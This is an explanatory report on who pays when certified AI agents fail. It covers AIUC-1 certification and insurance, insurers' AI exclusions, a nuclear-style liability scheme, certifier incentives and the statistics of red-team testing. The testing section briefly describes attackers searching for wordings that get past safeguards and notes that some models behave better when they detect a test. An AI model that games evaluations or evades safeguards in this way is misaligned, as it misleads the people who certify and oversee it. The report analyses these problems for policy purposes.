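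Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, and Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that it has since raised $40 million. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society, such as helping with cyberattacks.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. The developer chooses an agent to certify, and AIUC's staff look for gaps in the agent's safeguards and help the developer fix them. AIUC then tests the agent with thousands of attack scenarios, for example by trying to make it leak data, invent facts or use a tool it shouldn't. An outside auditor then examines the evidence and judges whether the agent meets the standard. Schellman was the first authorised auditor, and BSI, the British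 standards and certification group, now audits operational controls for the scheme. AIUC issues the certificate and repeats its technical tests every three months.

The test results are also meant to help insurers set a price. In February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices, announced the first policy based on the certificate. Its agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The policy covers financial losses from invented facts and leaked data, and traditional insurers back it, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, links the insurance to the Lloyd's of London market. ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't include the policy's limit, exclusions or insurer, so outsiders can't tell how large a loss the policy would cover.

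Armilla, a competitor, is more open about its coverage limits. In March 2026 it began offering up to $25 million of cover per organisation, according to FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M as Traditional Insurers Retreat* (2026). Armilla insures against legal costs and liabilities that arise when an AI system doesn't perform as intended.

Other companies have obtained the AIUC-1 certificate, including UiPath, which sells automation software, and Fieldguide (2026), which sells software for auditors. A certified company hasn't necessarily bought the insurance.

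### Who pays when a certified agent fails

Suppose a hotel chain uses a certified voice agent, and the agent reads guests' card details to callers who ask for them. The guests and their banks lose $12 million, and the developer is legally responsible. Its insurance policy pays up to $10 million after the developer pays the first $500,000, so the insurer pays $10 million and the developer pays $2 million. If the policy covers only the version that AIUC tested and the hotel was using a newer one, the developer owes the whole $12 million. The hotel might have to pay instead if its contract with the developer limits the developer's liability.

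The auditor pays only if someone proves that its carelessness caused the loss. The insurer might try to prove this, since an insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue others. But the auditor would point out that it only reviewed the evidence and that AIUC ran the technical tests. AIUC could also face a negligence claim, and *Dekens* suggests that much would depend on what it had agreed to test.

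Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, criticises AIUC for having too many roles. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. The developer also chooses its auditor. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own business, which gives them a reason to test properly.

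Their reply is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears, which isn't public. If traditional insurers pay the claims and AIUC earns mainly fees and commission, AIUC would gain from every certificate it issued and would suffer only later, when insurers raised their prices or stopped working with it. Insurance also encourages AIUC to test mainly for the losses the policies cover. For example, a leaked database leads to a claim within months, but an agent that helps a stranger plan a cyberattack may never lead to one. Zeltser notes that some of the safety and society requirements can be met with documents alone. Insurers probably have the least at stake in those areas.

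### Exclusions for AI

A few specialist insurers have begun to cover AI, but general insurers have been preparing to exclude it. American International Group, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims, according to S&P Global, citing the Financial Times. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Berkley had already written a broader exclusion, which Insure Your Agent identifies as form PC 51380.

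| Form | Type of policy | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| **CG 40 47** (Verisk) | General liability | Injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
| **CG 40 48** (Verisk) | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury |
| **CG 35 08** (Verisk) | Liability for products and completed work | Injury and property damage |
| **PC 51380** (Berkley) | Directors' liability, professional liability and fiduciary liability | Almost any claim over the use or development of AI |

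Verisk's definition of generative AI covers a model trained on data that can create "content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That wording is broad, and an insurer might argue that a program that reads chest scans creates a response whenever it flags a tumour.

Berkley's form matters most to certifiers because professional liability insurance normally pays when a client or third party sues an auditor for careless work. An AI auditor with this exclusion in its policy might have no cover for its main business. If most insurers adopted such wording, notified bodies would find it hard to meet the EU's requirement that they carry "appropriate" insurance.

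Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were asking regulators to approve Verisk's forms for excluding AI, but that nobody knew how many would use them. Older policies that don't mention AI may still cover it. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, argues that without exclusions, insurers might refuse to cover some businesses at all. But an insurer that excludes AI could lose customers to one that charges extra for it. The OECD's *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* recommends that insurers cover AI on condition that customers manage its risks, as they already do with cybersecurity.

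### Why catastrophes are hard to insure

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but they have none for AI catastrophes, and last year's tests may reveal little about next year's models.

Failures can also happen together. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. Their insurer will pay an average of $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will have to pay more than $200 million in fewer than one year in 500, so it can charge each company a little over $100,000. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same model, and it fails everywhere at once in one year out of 100. The average cost is still $100 million, but in the bad year the insurer owes $10 billion. It has to keep nearly all of that money available, and if investors want an extra 5% a year for putting it at risk, that adds about $500 million to the annual cost. Each company's premium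 rises to about $600,000, although its own risk hasn't changed.

Another problem is the size of the potential losses. The FRONTIER Act bill treats $1 billion of property damage as a catastrophe, which is 40 times Armilla's highest limit. Few developers will buy enough cover unless the law requires it. A company worth $5 billion can't lose more than that, so insurance against a $50 billion disaster would mostly protect other people.

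### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s American insurers faced much the same problem with nuclear power. They had no record of reactor accidents, and a bad accident might have ruined any insurer. Power companies didn't want to build reactors without insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combined private insurance with a government guarantee and capped the industry's total liability. Operators later replaced most of the government's share by agreeing to pay for one another's accidents.

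The operator of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of insurance for each site from a pool of insurers, so that no single company carries the whole risk. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the insurance and the maximum contributions add up to roughly $16.3 billion.

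A $5 billion accident would therefore use up the first $500 million and leave $4.5 billion for the operators, or about $47 million per reactor, which they could pay in two years. After a $60 billion accident, victims would be nearly $44 billion short. The Act commits Congress to considering further help but doesn't guarantee any. Compensation for the Fukushima disaster in Japan has passed ¥10 trillion, several times the American limit.

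The scheme also covers other companies that might be liable, such as a reactor's designer or a careless contractor. Victims can still sue them, but the same two layers pay. A private inspector of a reactor could therefore be at fault without facing bankruptcy, and victims' compensation wouldn't depend on the inspector's wealth. For the most serious accidents, operators may have to give up the defence that they took reasonable care.

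The Act's largest test has been the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million in compensation and legal costs, well within the first layer. No accident has ever required the second layer. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to 2065.

### A nuclear-style scheme for AI

Cristian Trout proposed adapting this approach to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers of the most advanced AI models would be liable for catastrophes without proof of carelessness, but only up to a limit, and they would have to carry insurance. No other company would be liable, so an auditor would owe victims nothing. Trout expects insurers to study the risks closely and press for stricter safety rules, as nuclear insurers have done. For losses too large for any insurer, Trout suggests in a second paper that the government cover developers in return for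 fees based on experts' estimates of the danger.

Such a scheme would help victims of a disaster costing a few billion dollars, because they would not have to find out which company had been careless or whether it could pay. But a second layer would be much harder to fund than in the nuclear industry. If five leading developers had to raise as much as America's reactor operators, each would owe more than $3 billion. A major AI disaster might also make investors abandon the whole industry, leaving the other developers short of money when they had to contribute. And they might object to insuring a competitor they consider reckless.

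A cap also works as a subsidy, because the company doesn't pay for damage above it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth only about $600,000 a year per nuclear reactor, but that figure depends on how likely a very large accident is, which nobody can estimate well for AI. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes increasing liability instead. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. The developer would then pay while it still had money, though the court would have to estimate how close the catastrophe had been.

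A cap is also easier to accept for reactors because each has a known owner and location, and a federal agency must license it and can shut it down. Nobody has that kind of control over downloaded copies of an AI model. If a criminal group altered a copy and used it in an attack two years later, a court would first have to decide whether the original developer's insurance covered the attack.

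## How the cases compare

The ten cases differ in who pays the certifier, what it vouches for and what it can lose. Rating agencies and financial auditors have separate rows in the table because the law treats them so differently.

| Case | Who pays | What the certifier vouches for | Whom it can owe damages | Standard of fault | Cap | Other sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TÜV Rheinland and PIP** | Manufacturer | Quality system and design file | Patients and distributors in France; patients in Germany, though none has won | Negligence | None | Loss of designation |
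| **Notified bodies under the EU AI Act** | Developer | Compliance with the Act | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | None in the Act | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; loss of designation |
| **Ship classification societies** | Shipowner | Condition of the ship | Victims of accidents and oil spills in some countries; EU states seeking reimbursement | Negligence in Genoa (under appeal); recklessness for the Erika | None for victims; €4 million or more for deaths and injuries if an EU state sets one | Criminal fines; loss of authorisation |
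| **Credit rating agencies** | Bond issuer | Likelihood of repayment | Investors | Negligence in Australia; recklessness or worse in US fraud claims; gross negligence or intent under EU rules | None | Penalties from regulators |
| **Financial auditors** | Audited company | Past accounts | The company; investors in public offerings | Negligence; under section 11, the auditor must prove that it took care | Offering price under section 11; €16 million in Germany for ordinary negligence | Fines; loss of the right to audit |
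| **Pollution auditors in Gujarat** | Factory, at a fixed fee | Pollution readings | Nobody under the scheme | None | None | Loss of certification |
| **US government licences** | Taxpayers or applicants | Safety under the relevant statute | Victims, if an official broke a mandatory rule | Negligence | No general cap | Mainly political |
| **California's SB 813** | Developer | Control of stated AI risks | Courts would have to decide | Probably negligence | None | Loss of designation |
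| **FRONTIER Act (July bill)** | Developer | Acceptable safeguards | After a catastrophe, only the seriously injured and families of the dead | Wilful misconduct | None | Loss of licence |
| **Self-driving operators in Britain** | Passengers and other customers | Nothing; it supervises journeys | Mainly the insurer that has already paid the victim | None for the insurer; some breach by the operator | Property damage only | Fines; loss of licence; prison for lying about safety |
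| **UL and AIUC** | Manufacturer or developer | Success in stated tests | People harmed by a danger it agreed to check | Negligence | None | Loss of insurers' trust |

The company under assessment usually pays the assessor. Gujarat's factories still pay too, but they can no longer choose.

No law or court in these cases has made an outside certifier pay damages for harm that a careful assessment failed to prevent. Liability without fault falls on others, such as product makers, motor insurers and nuclear operators. Section 11 comes closest, but an auditor can avoid liability by proving that it investigated reasonably. But a certifier that had done careful work could still lose its licence under either Ohio's bill or the FRONTIER Act.

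Lawmakers have capped liability where the claimants were a group they could count, such as the buyers in one share offering, or a single known party, such as the audited company. No cap in the table limits what a certifier owes an injured person who sues it directly.

Certifiers have lost cases mainly over things they could have checked, such as PIP's purchases of gel or the missing instructions on the Al Salam Boccaccio '98. The Australian judgment against S&P is an exception because it concerned a prediction.

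### What a certifier can afford to lose

Damages are a weak deterrent for people who can't pay them. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the liability as $30,000, because they have nothing more to lose.

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss, so the expected harm is $10 million. A certifier that is liable for outcomes and has $50 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected payment is at most $0.5 million. Damages give it a twentieth of the incentive it would have if it could pay in full. With $5 million in assets, it would have a two-hundredth of that incentive, and with $500 million, half. Dari Mattiacci (2003) points out that a legal cap has the same effect as a lack of assets. A $20 million cap would therefore make the certifier with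 $50 million behave like one with $20 million.

Whether the certifier takes the job depends on its fee. Suppose it charges $700,000 and a basic assessment costs it $300,000. Extra tests would cost another $300,000 and cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, preventing $5 million of expected harm to the public. The next table shows the certifier's average profit per certificate, assuming that the developer is bankrupt and that a certifier that skipped the extra tests always loses a negligence claim after a disaster.

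| Certifier's assets | Liable for | Profit if it skips the extra tests | Profit if it runs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$50 million** | Outcomes | −$100,000 | −$150,000 |
| **$50 million** | Negligence | −$100,000 | $100,000 |
| **$10 million** | Outcomes | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| **$10 million** | Negligence | $300,000 | $100,000 |

The richer certifier loses money whatever it does under liability for outcomes, so it will refuse the work. If it is liable only for negligence, it runs the tests and makes a profit. Shavell explains that liability for negligence gives the stronger incentive because taking proper care removes the liability completely, whereas under liability for outcomes, proper care only makes a payment less likely.

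The certifier with less money skips the tests under both rules and accepts the work. Liability for outcomes can therefore leave the market to the certifiers with the least to lose. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) warned that very few people would audit AI if their responsibility were too heavy. Those who remained might also be the ones who skip the tests.

The fee covers the risk only if what is left after costs is at least the chance of disaster multiplied by the most the certifier can lose. Here a basic assessment leaves $400,000, so with a 1% chance of disaster, the certifier breaks even if the most it can lose is $40 million. If the chance were 2%, it would break even at $20 million. Under liability for outcomes, a certifier able to pay the whole $1 billion would need a fee of at least $5.6 million, even if it ran the extra tests.

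A liability cap can bring the richer certifier back, but a low cap also removes its reason to be careful. With a $20 million cap, it would earn $200,000 by skipping the tests and at most $100,000 by running them. Under liability for negligence, it would earn more by running the tests only if the cap exceeded $30 million.

The advantage of negligence depends on how courts treat causation. The extra tests would prevent only half of the disasters. If courts made a careless certifier pay for only that half, its expected payment would fall to $250,000, less than the tests cost. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* adds that liability for outcomes can produce more care than negligence when care costs money instead of effort, partly because a firm that may go bankrupt is spending money it might lose anyway. That effect is tiny here because the disaster is so unlikely. Under liability for outcomes, it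 raises the most that the $50 million certifier would spend on the tests from $250,000 to about $251,000.

Insurance improves these incentives only if the insurer can see how carefully the certifier works. Before the insurer's own costs, a $100 million policy would cost about $1 million per certificate for a certifier that skipped the tests and $500,000 for one that ran them. The saving would exceed the cost of the tests. If the insurer can't tell which certifiers run the tests, it will charge them all the same. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance can then reduce care, partly because the premium leaves the insured firm with less of its own money at stake. Requiring a minimum level of assets may work better in that case.

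A $100 million policy would also be hard to buy. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) puts the limits of recent AI liability policies in the tens of millions of dollars per organisation, and notes that a promise to pay is worth only what someone can collect. Even a wealthy firm could leave little to collect by doing its AI work through a small subsidiary. One of Shavell's remedies is to hold the parent company liable as well.

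### How many tests it takes

In the example, the 1% chance is known, but a real certifier has to estimate it, and ruling out rare failures takes an enormous number of tests.

If a system fails at rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so after that many tests without a failure, a certifier can rule out a failure rate above *p* with 95% confidence. Doctors use the same rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons that after 100 operations without a particular complication, its true rate could still be as high as 3%.

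*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI. Ruling out a 1% rate of harmful answers takes 299 tests. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000, and one in a million takes about three million. If one of those three million tests failed, the certifier would need about 4.7 million in total to support the same claim. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for the 1% claim, but a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand requests would pass all 520 tests 59% of the time.

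Even one failure in a million requests may be too many, because a chatbot that answered a billion requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent of one another and resemble real use. Test writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. Kaur calculates that if requests come in groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, the effective number of tests is about 29% of the actual number, so three million tests would count as fewer than 900,000 independent ones.

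Using more AI testers may not help much either, if they use the same model as the system they are testing. According to a formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow from survey statistics, if the testers' oversights have a correlation of 0.5, no number of testers is worth more than two independent ones.

Three million tests of version 3 of a model support a claim about version 4 only if the update didn't change the relevant behaviour. Customers also find new uses for models. Kaur compared two sets of test requests with 9,089 real ones and found that the test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. That comparison covers ordinary use, so it doesn't measure how well the tests represent attacks.

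The rule is least reliable against attackers because they don't choose requests at random. If one wording in a million gets past a model's safeguards, an attacker can search for it, use it every time and publish it. Some models also behave better when they detect a test, so a perfect score is less convincing no matter how many tests they took.

Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts by acting like attackers. Kaur imagines a campaign that would break 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. An ordinary test would need about 4,400 requests to give as much evidence about failures that occur once in a thousand requests. But a hundred attempts that build on one another still count as one campaign. The certifier also can learn the 90% figure only by testing its method on a model it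 already knows to be dangerous, and few developers publish such figures.

A certifier can establish some things without estimating a failure rate. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes auditing whether a particular system has kept to its mandate. The auditor could, for example, compare an agent's payments with the limits its owner set.

### A certificate with a number on it

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate that would guarantee a maximum failure rate. A public authority would first decide what rate is acceptable and which conditions the certificate should cover, such as glare or scratches on a car's camera. The developer would then run the statistical tests.

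To test a system that recognises pedestrians, the program starts with images the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies of each. It records how strongly the system favours its most likely wrong answer for each copy. If those scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after rescaling, the program uses the curve to estimate how often an alteration would cause a mistake. It averages the estimates over all the images and adds a margin of error. The system passes if the result is below the authority's limit.

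This has advantages over a general statement that a system is safe. The authority has to decide openly how much risk is acceptable, and another laboratory can repeat the test without seeing inside the model. The test is also practical for fairly common failures. About 23,000 images are enough to measure a failure rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, according to the margin-of-error formula that Levy and Perl use.

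Their own example, automatic emergency braking, is much more ambitious. They adopt aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours but report no measured failure rate for any braking system. At that limit, their formula would require about 2.3 billion billion images, while a test that counted failures and found none would need about 4.6 billion images. They also compare a failure rate per altered image with a limit per hour of driving, without explaining how to convert one into the other.

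The bell-curve assumption is another weak point, because the estimate depends on the curve's extreme tail. In one experiment with language models, the method came within 0.17 percentage points of the true figures, which were around 94%. That is close, but an error of 0.17 points is 1.7 million times a limit of one in a billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that language models' scores often don't follow a bell curve, in which case the formal guarantee doesn't hold. The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks or unfamiliar conditions. Because the test starts with correctly classified images, it leaves out pedestrians whom the system misses on a clear day.

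Levy and Perl are encouraged by aviation, where they say nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software certified under the industry's main standard. That may be weak evidence that certification prevents crashes, since the MCAS software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes did roughly what Boeing had designed it to do.

A court could check whether the certifier had followed the published sampling plan, which is the certificate's best feature for liability. A certifier could reasonably accept liability for departing from the plan, but it would be unwise to guarantee no more than one failure in a billion.

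### Competition for lenient certifiers

Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Competition can make certifiers faster and cheaper, but developers may choose the one most likely to approve them.

Suppose a certificate is worth $1 million to a developer. A strict certifier approves 80% of applicants and a lenient one approves 95%, so the developer would pay the lenient one $150,000 more. The lenient certifier also saves $300,000 by skipping the extra tests from the earlier example. Leniency is therefore worth $450,000 per client to the certifier, and liability will deter leniency only if it costs the certifier more than that per client.

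For the certifier with $50 million, liability for negligence costs $500,000 if victims win every case they should, which is just enough to deter leniency. If they win only four out of five, it costs $400,000 and leniency is profitable. The German PIP cases suggest that real victims of careless certifiers probably win far less often than that. Liability for outcomes costs the lenient certifier only $250,000 more than the strict one, because the strict one can be liable too.

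These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much AI developers shop for approval. The best evidence that such shopping matters comes from Gujarat, where the same audit firms reported more honestly once factories could no longer choose them. Ghanem and Al-Bander score an auditor's independence from 0, for a company that reviews itself, to 3, for an auditor that someone else appoints and pays. An outside firm paid by the company it audits scores 2, and most outside audits of algorithms are done this way.

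The EU AI Act's rules on applications and refusals make it harder for a developer to try another notified body after one has refused certification, but the developer can still choose a lenient one at the start.

### Seven designs

A legislature can combine the ways of giving a certifier something to lose. The table compares what each would do on its own.

| Design | Care | Refusal to certify | Lenient certifiers | Compensation |
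|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Liability for outcomes** | Weak unless the certifier can pay most of the loss | Likely, starting with those best able to pay | Favours certifiers with few assets | No need to prove carelessness, but limited to what the certifier has |
| **Liability for negligence** | Stronger for the same assets, if victims can prove carelessness | Less likely, though legal costs remain | Punishes skipped checks more than generous judgements | Nothing if the certifier was careful |
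| **Liability for gross negligence or misconduct only** | Little beyond the minimum | Rare | Leniency costs almost nothing | Rare |
| **Liability cap** | Weaker as the cap falls | Less likely | Narrows the advantage of poorer certifiers | Large losses mostly unpaid |
| **Bond** | Strong if inspectors can trigger it | Shuts out some small certifiers | Keeps out those with nothing to lose | Certain but small |
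| **Loss of licence** | Strong if inspections are frequent and the licence is valuable | Likely if careful certifiers can lose it too | Weak if officials can't spare the certifier | None |
| **Pooled insurance** | Depends on the pool's checks | Less likely | Few, if the pool chooses the certifier | Good up to the pool's limit |

A certifier owes damages only if a disaster happens, but it can lose its bond or licence as soon as someone discovers careless work. If a certifier has deposited a $5 million bond and inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing that it skipped the extra tests, skipping them costs it $500,000 on average. A certifier with $50 million to lose has the same incentive from a 1% chance of disaster. A small certifier can therefore have good reason to be careful even though it could never pay for a catastrophe.

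Burnat and Davidson's mathematical model of AI developers supports the same conclusion. In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the developer does nothing to prevent it. The chance is still 37% when customers find it hard to switch and nobody audits independently. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent auditing lowers it to zero. They chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

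A government setting the bond would face a trade-off that Shavell found for minimum asset requirements. A higher requirement keeps out firms with too little at stake, but it also keeps out some firms whose work is worth having. In his model, the best requirement is always lower than the full harm a firm could cause.

A licence is worth only the profit its holder expects to make from it. A certifier that makes $100,000 on each of 20 certificates a year would lose $20 million in profit if it lost its licence for ten years. A 10% chance of that is a serious threat, equal to an expected loss of $2 million. If price competition cut its profit to $10,000 per certificate, the expected loss would fall to $200,000, less than the cost of the extra tests. Fierce competition could therefore weaken loss of the licence as the main sanction in the FRONTIER Act.

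Limiting liability to misconduct has a further drawback for victims, because liability insurance usually excludes deliberate wrongdoing. A certifier that lied might have to pay from its own assets alone. Under the FRONTIER Act's immunity, victims of a catastrophe could sue only when insurance was least likely to pay them.

For a victim, the narrow safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues favour would differ little from ordinary negligence. Certifiers could plan for it more easily because they would know in advance what counted as reasonable care.

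Pooled insurance helps victims most, though it is harder to tell whether it would prevent harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that it could, particularly for catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers. Market pressure does little to prevent such harm, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Trout proposes that the law steer the leading developers towards one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, so that each developer would lose money if another was careless. The law would also forbid developers from insuring themselves through companies they own.

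Trout works for AIUC, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but didn't fund the research. The proposal concerns developers, but a single insurer for the whole industry could also hire the certifiers, as American fire insurers did when they backed UL. A certifier that was too lenient would then lose its main client. The insurer would also have great power over which companies could operate, and it would have no competitor to expose its mistakes.

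### Dividing responsibility in *Delegation Rights*

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, suggest how to divide responsibility for AI agents that act inside people's online accounts, for example to book travel. Under their proposal, a platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was automated. The agent's supplier would be responsible if the agent exceeded its instructions, the platform if it unfairly excluded certified agents or neglected its security, and the user for deliberate misuse.

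The certifier would be responsible for grossly negligent reviews, corruption and unmanaged conflicts of interest. It would also be responsible if it didn't update its standards after learning of a risk, or didn't follow its own published procedures.

Suppose an agent keeps buying tickets after its user has withdrawn permission, and she loses $5,000. If the certifier had promised to test for this but skipped the test, it would be responsible. If it ran the test but judged the result too generously, it would be responsible only if the mistake was gross.

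This division fits what certifiers can know. It is also close to the line American judges drew when they let claims proceed against UL for mishandling its own findings and against the government for licensing a vaccine without required data. A certifier could try to avoid responsibility by publishing undemanding procedures, so Zhang and Xu's preference for public oversight of certifiers matters.

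The paper presents its list as a set of principles, and acknowledges that its economic model doesn't lead to any one liability rule. The list leaves open whether the user herself could sue the certifier. The paper suggests that suppliers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond, but sets no such requirement for certifiers. A certifier could easily pay one user $5,000, but if the same fault cost a million users that much each, it would owe $5 billion.
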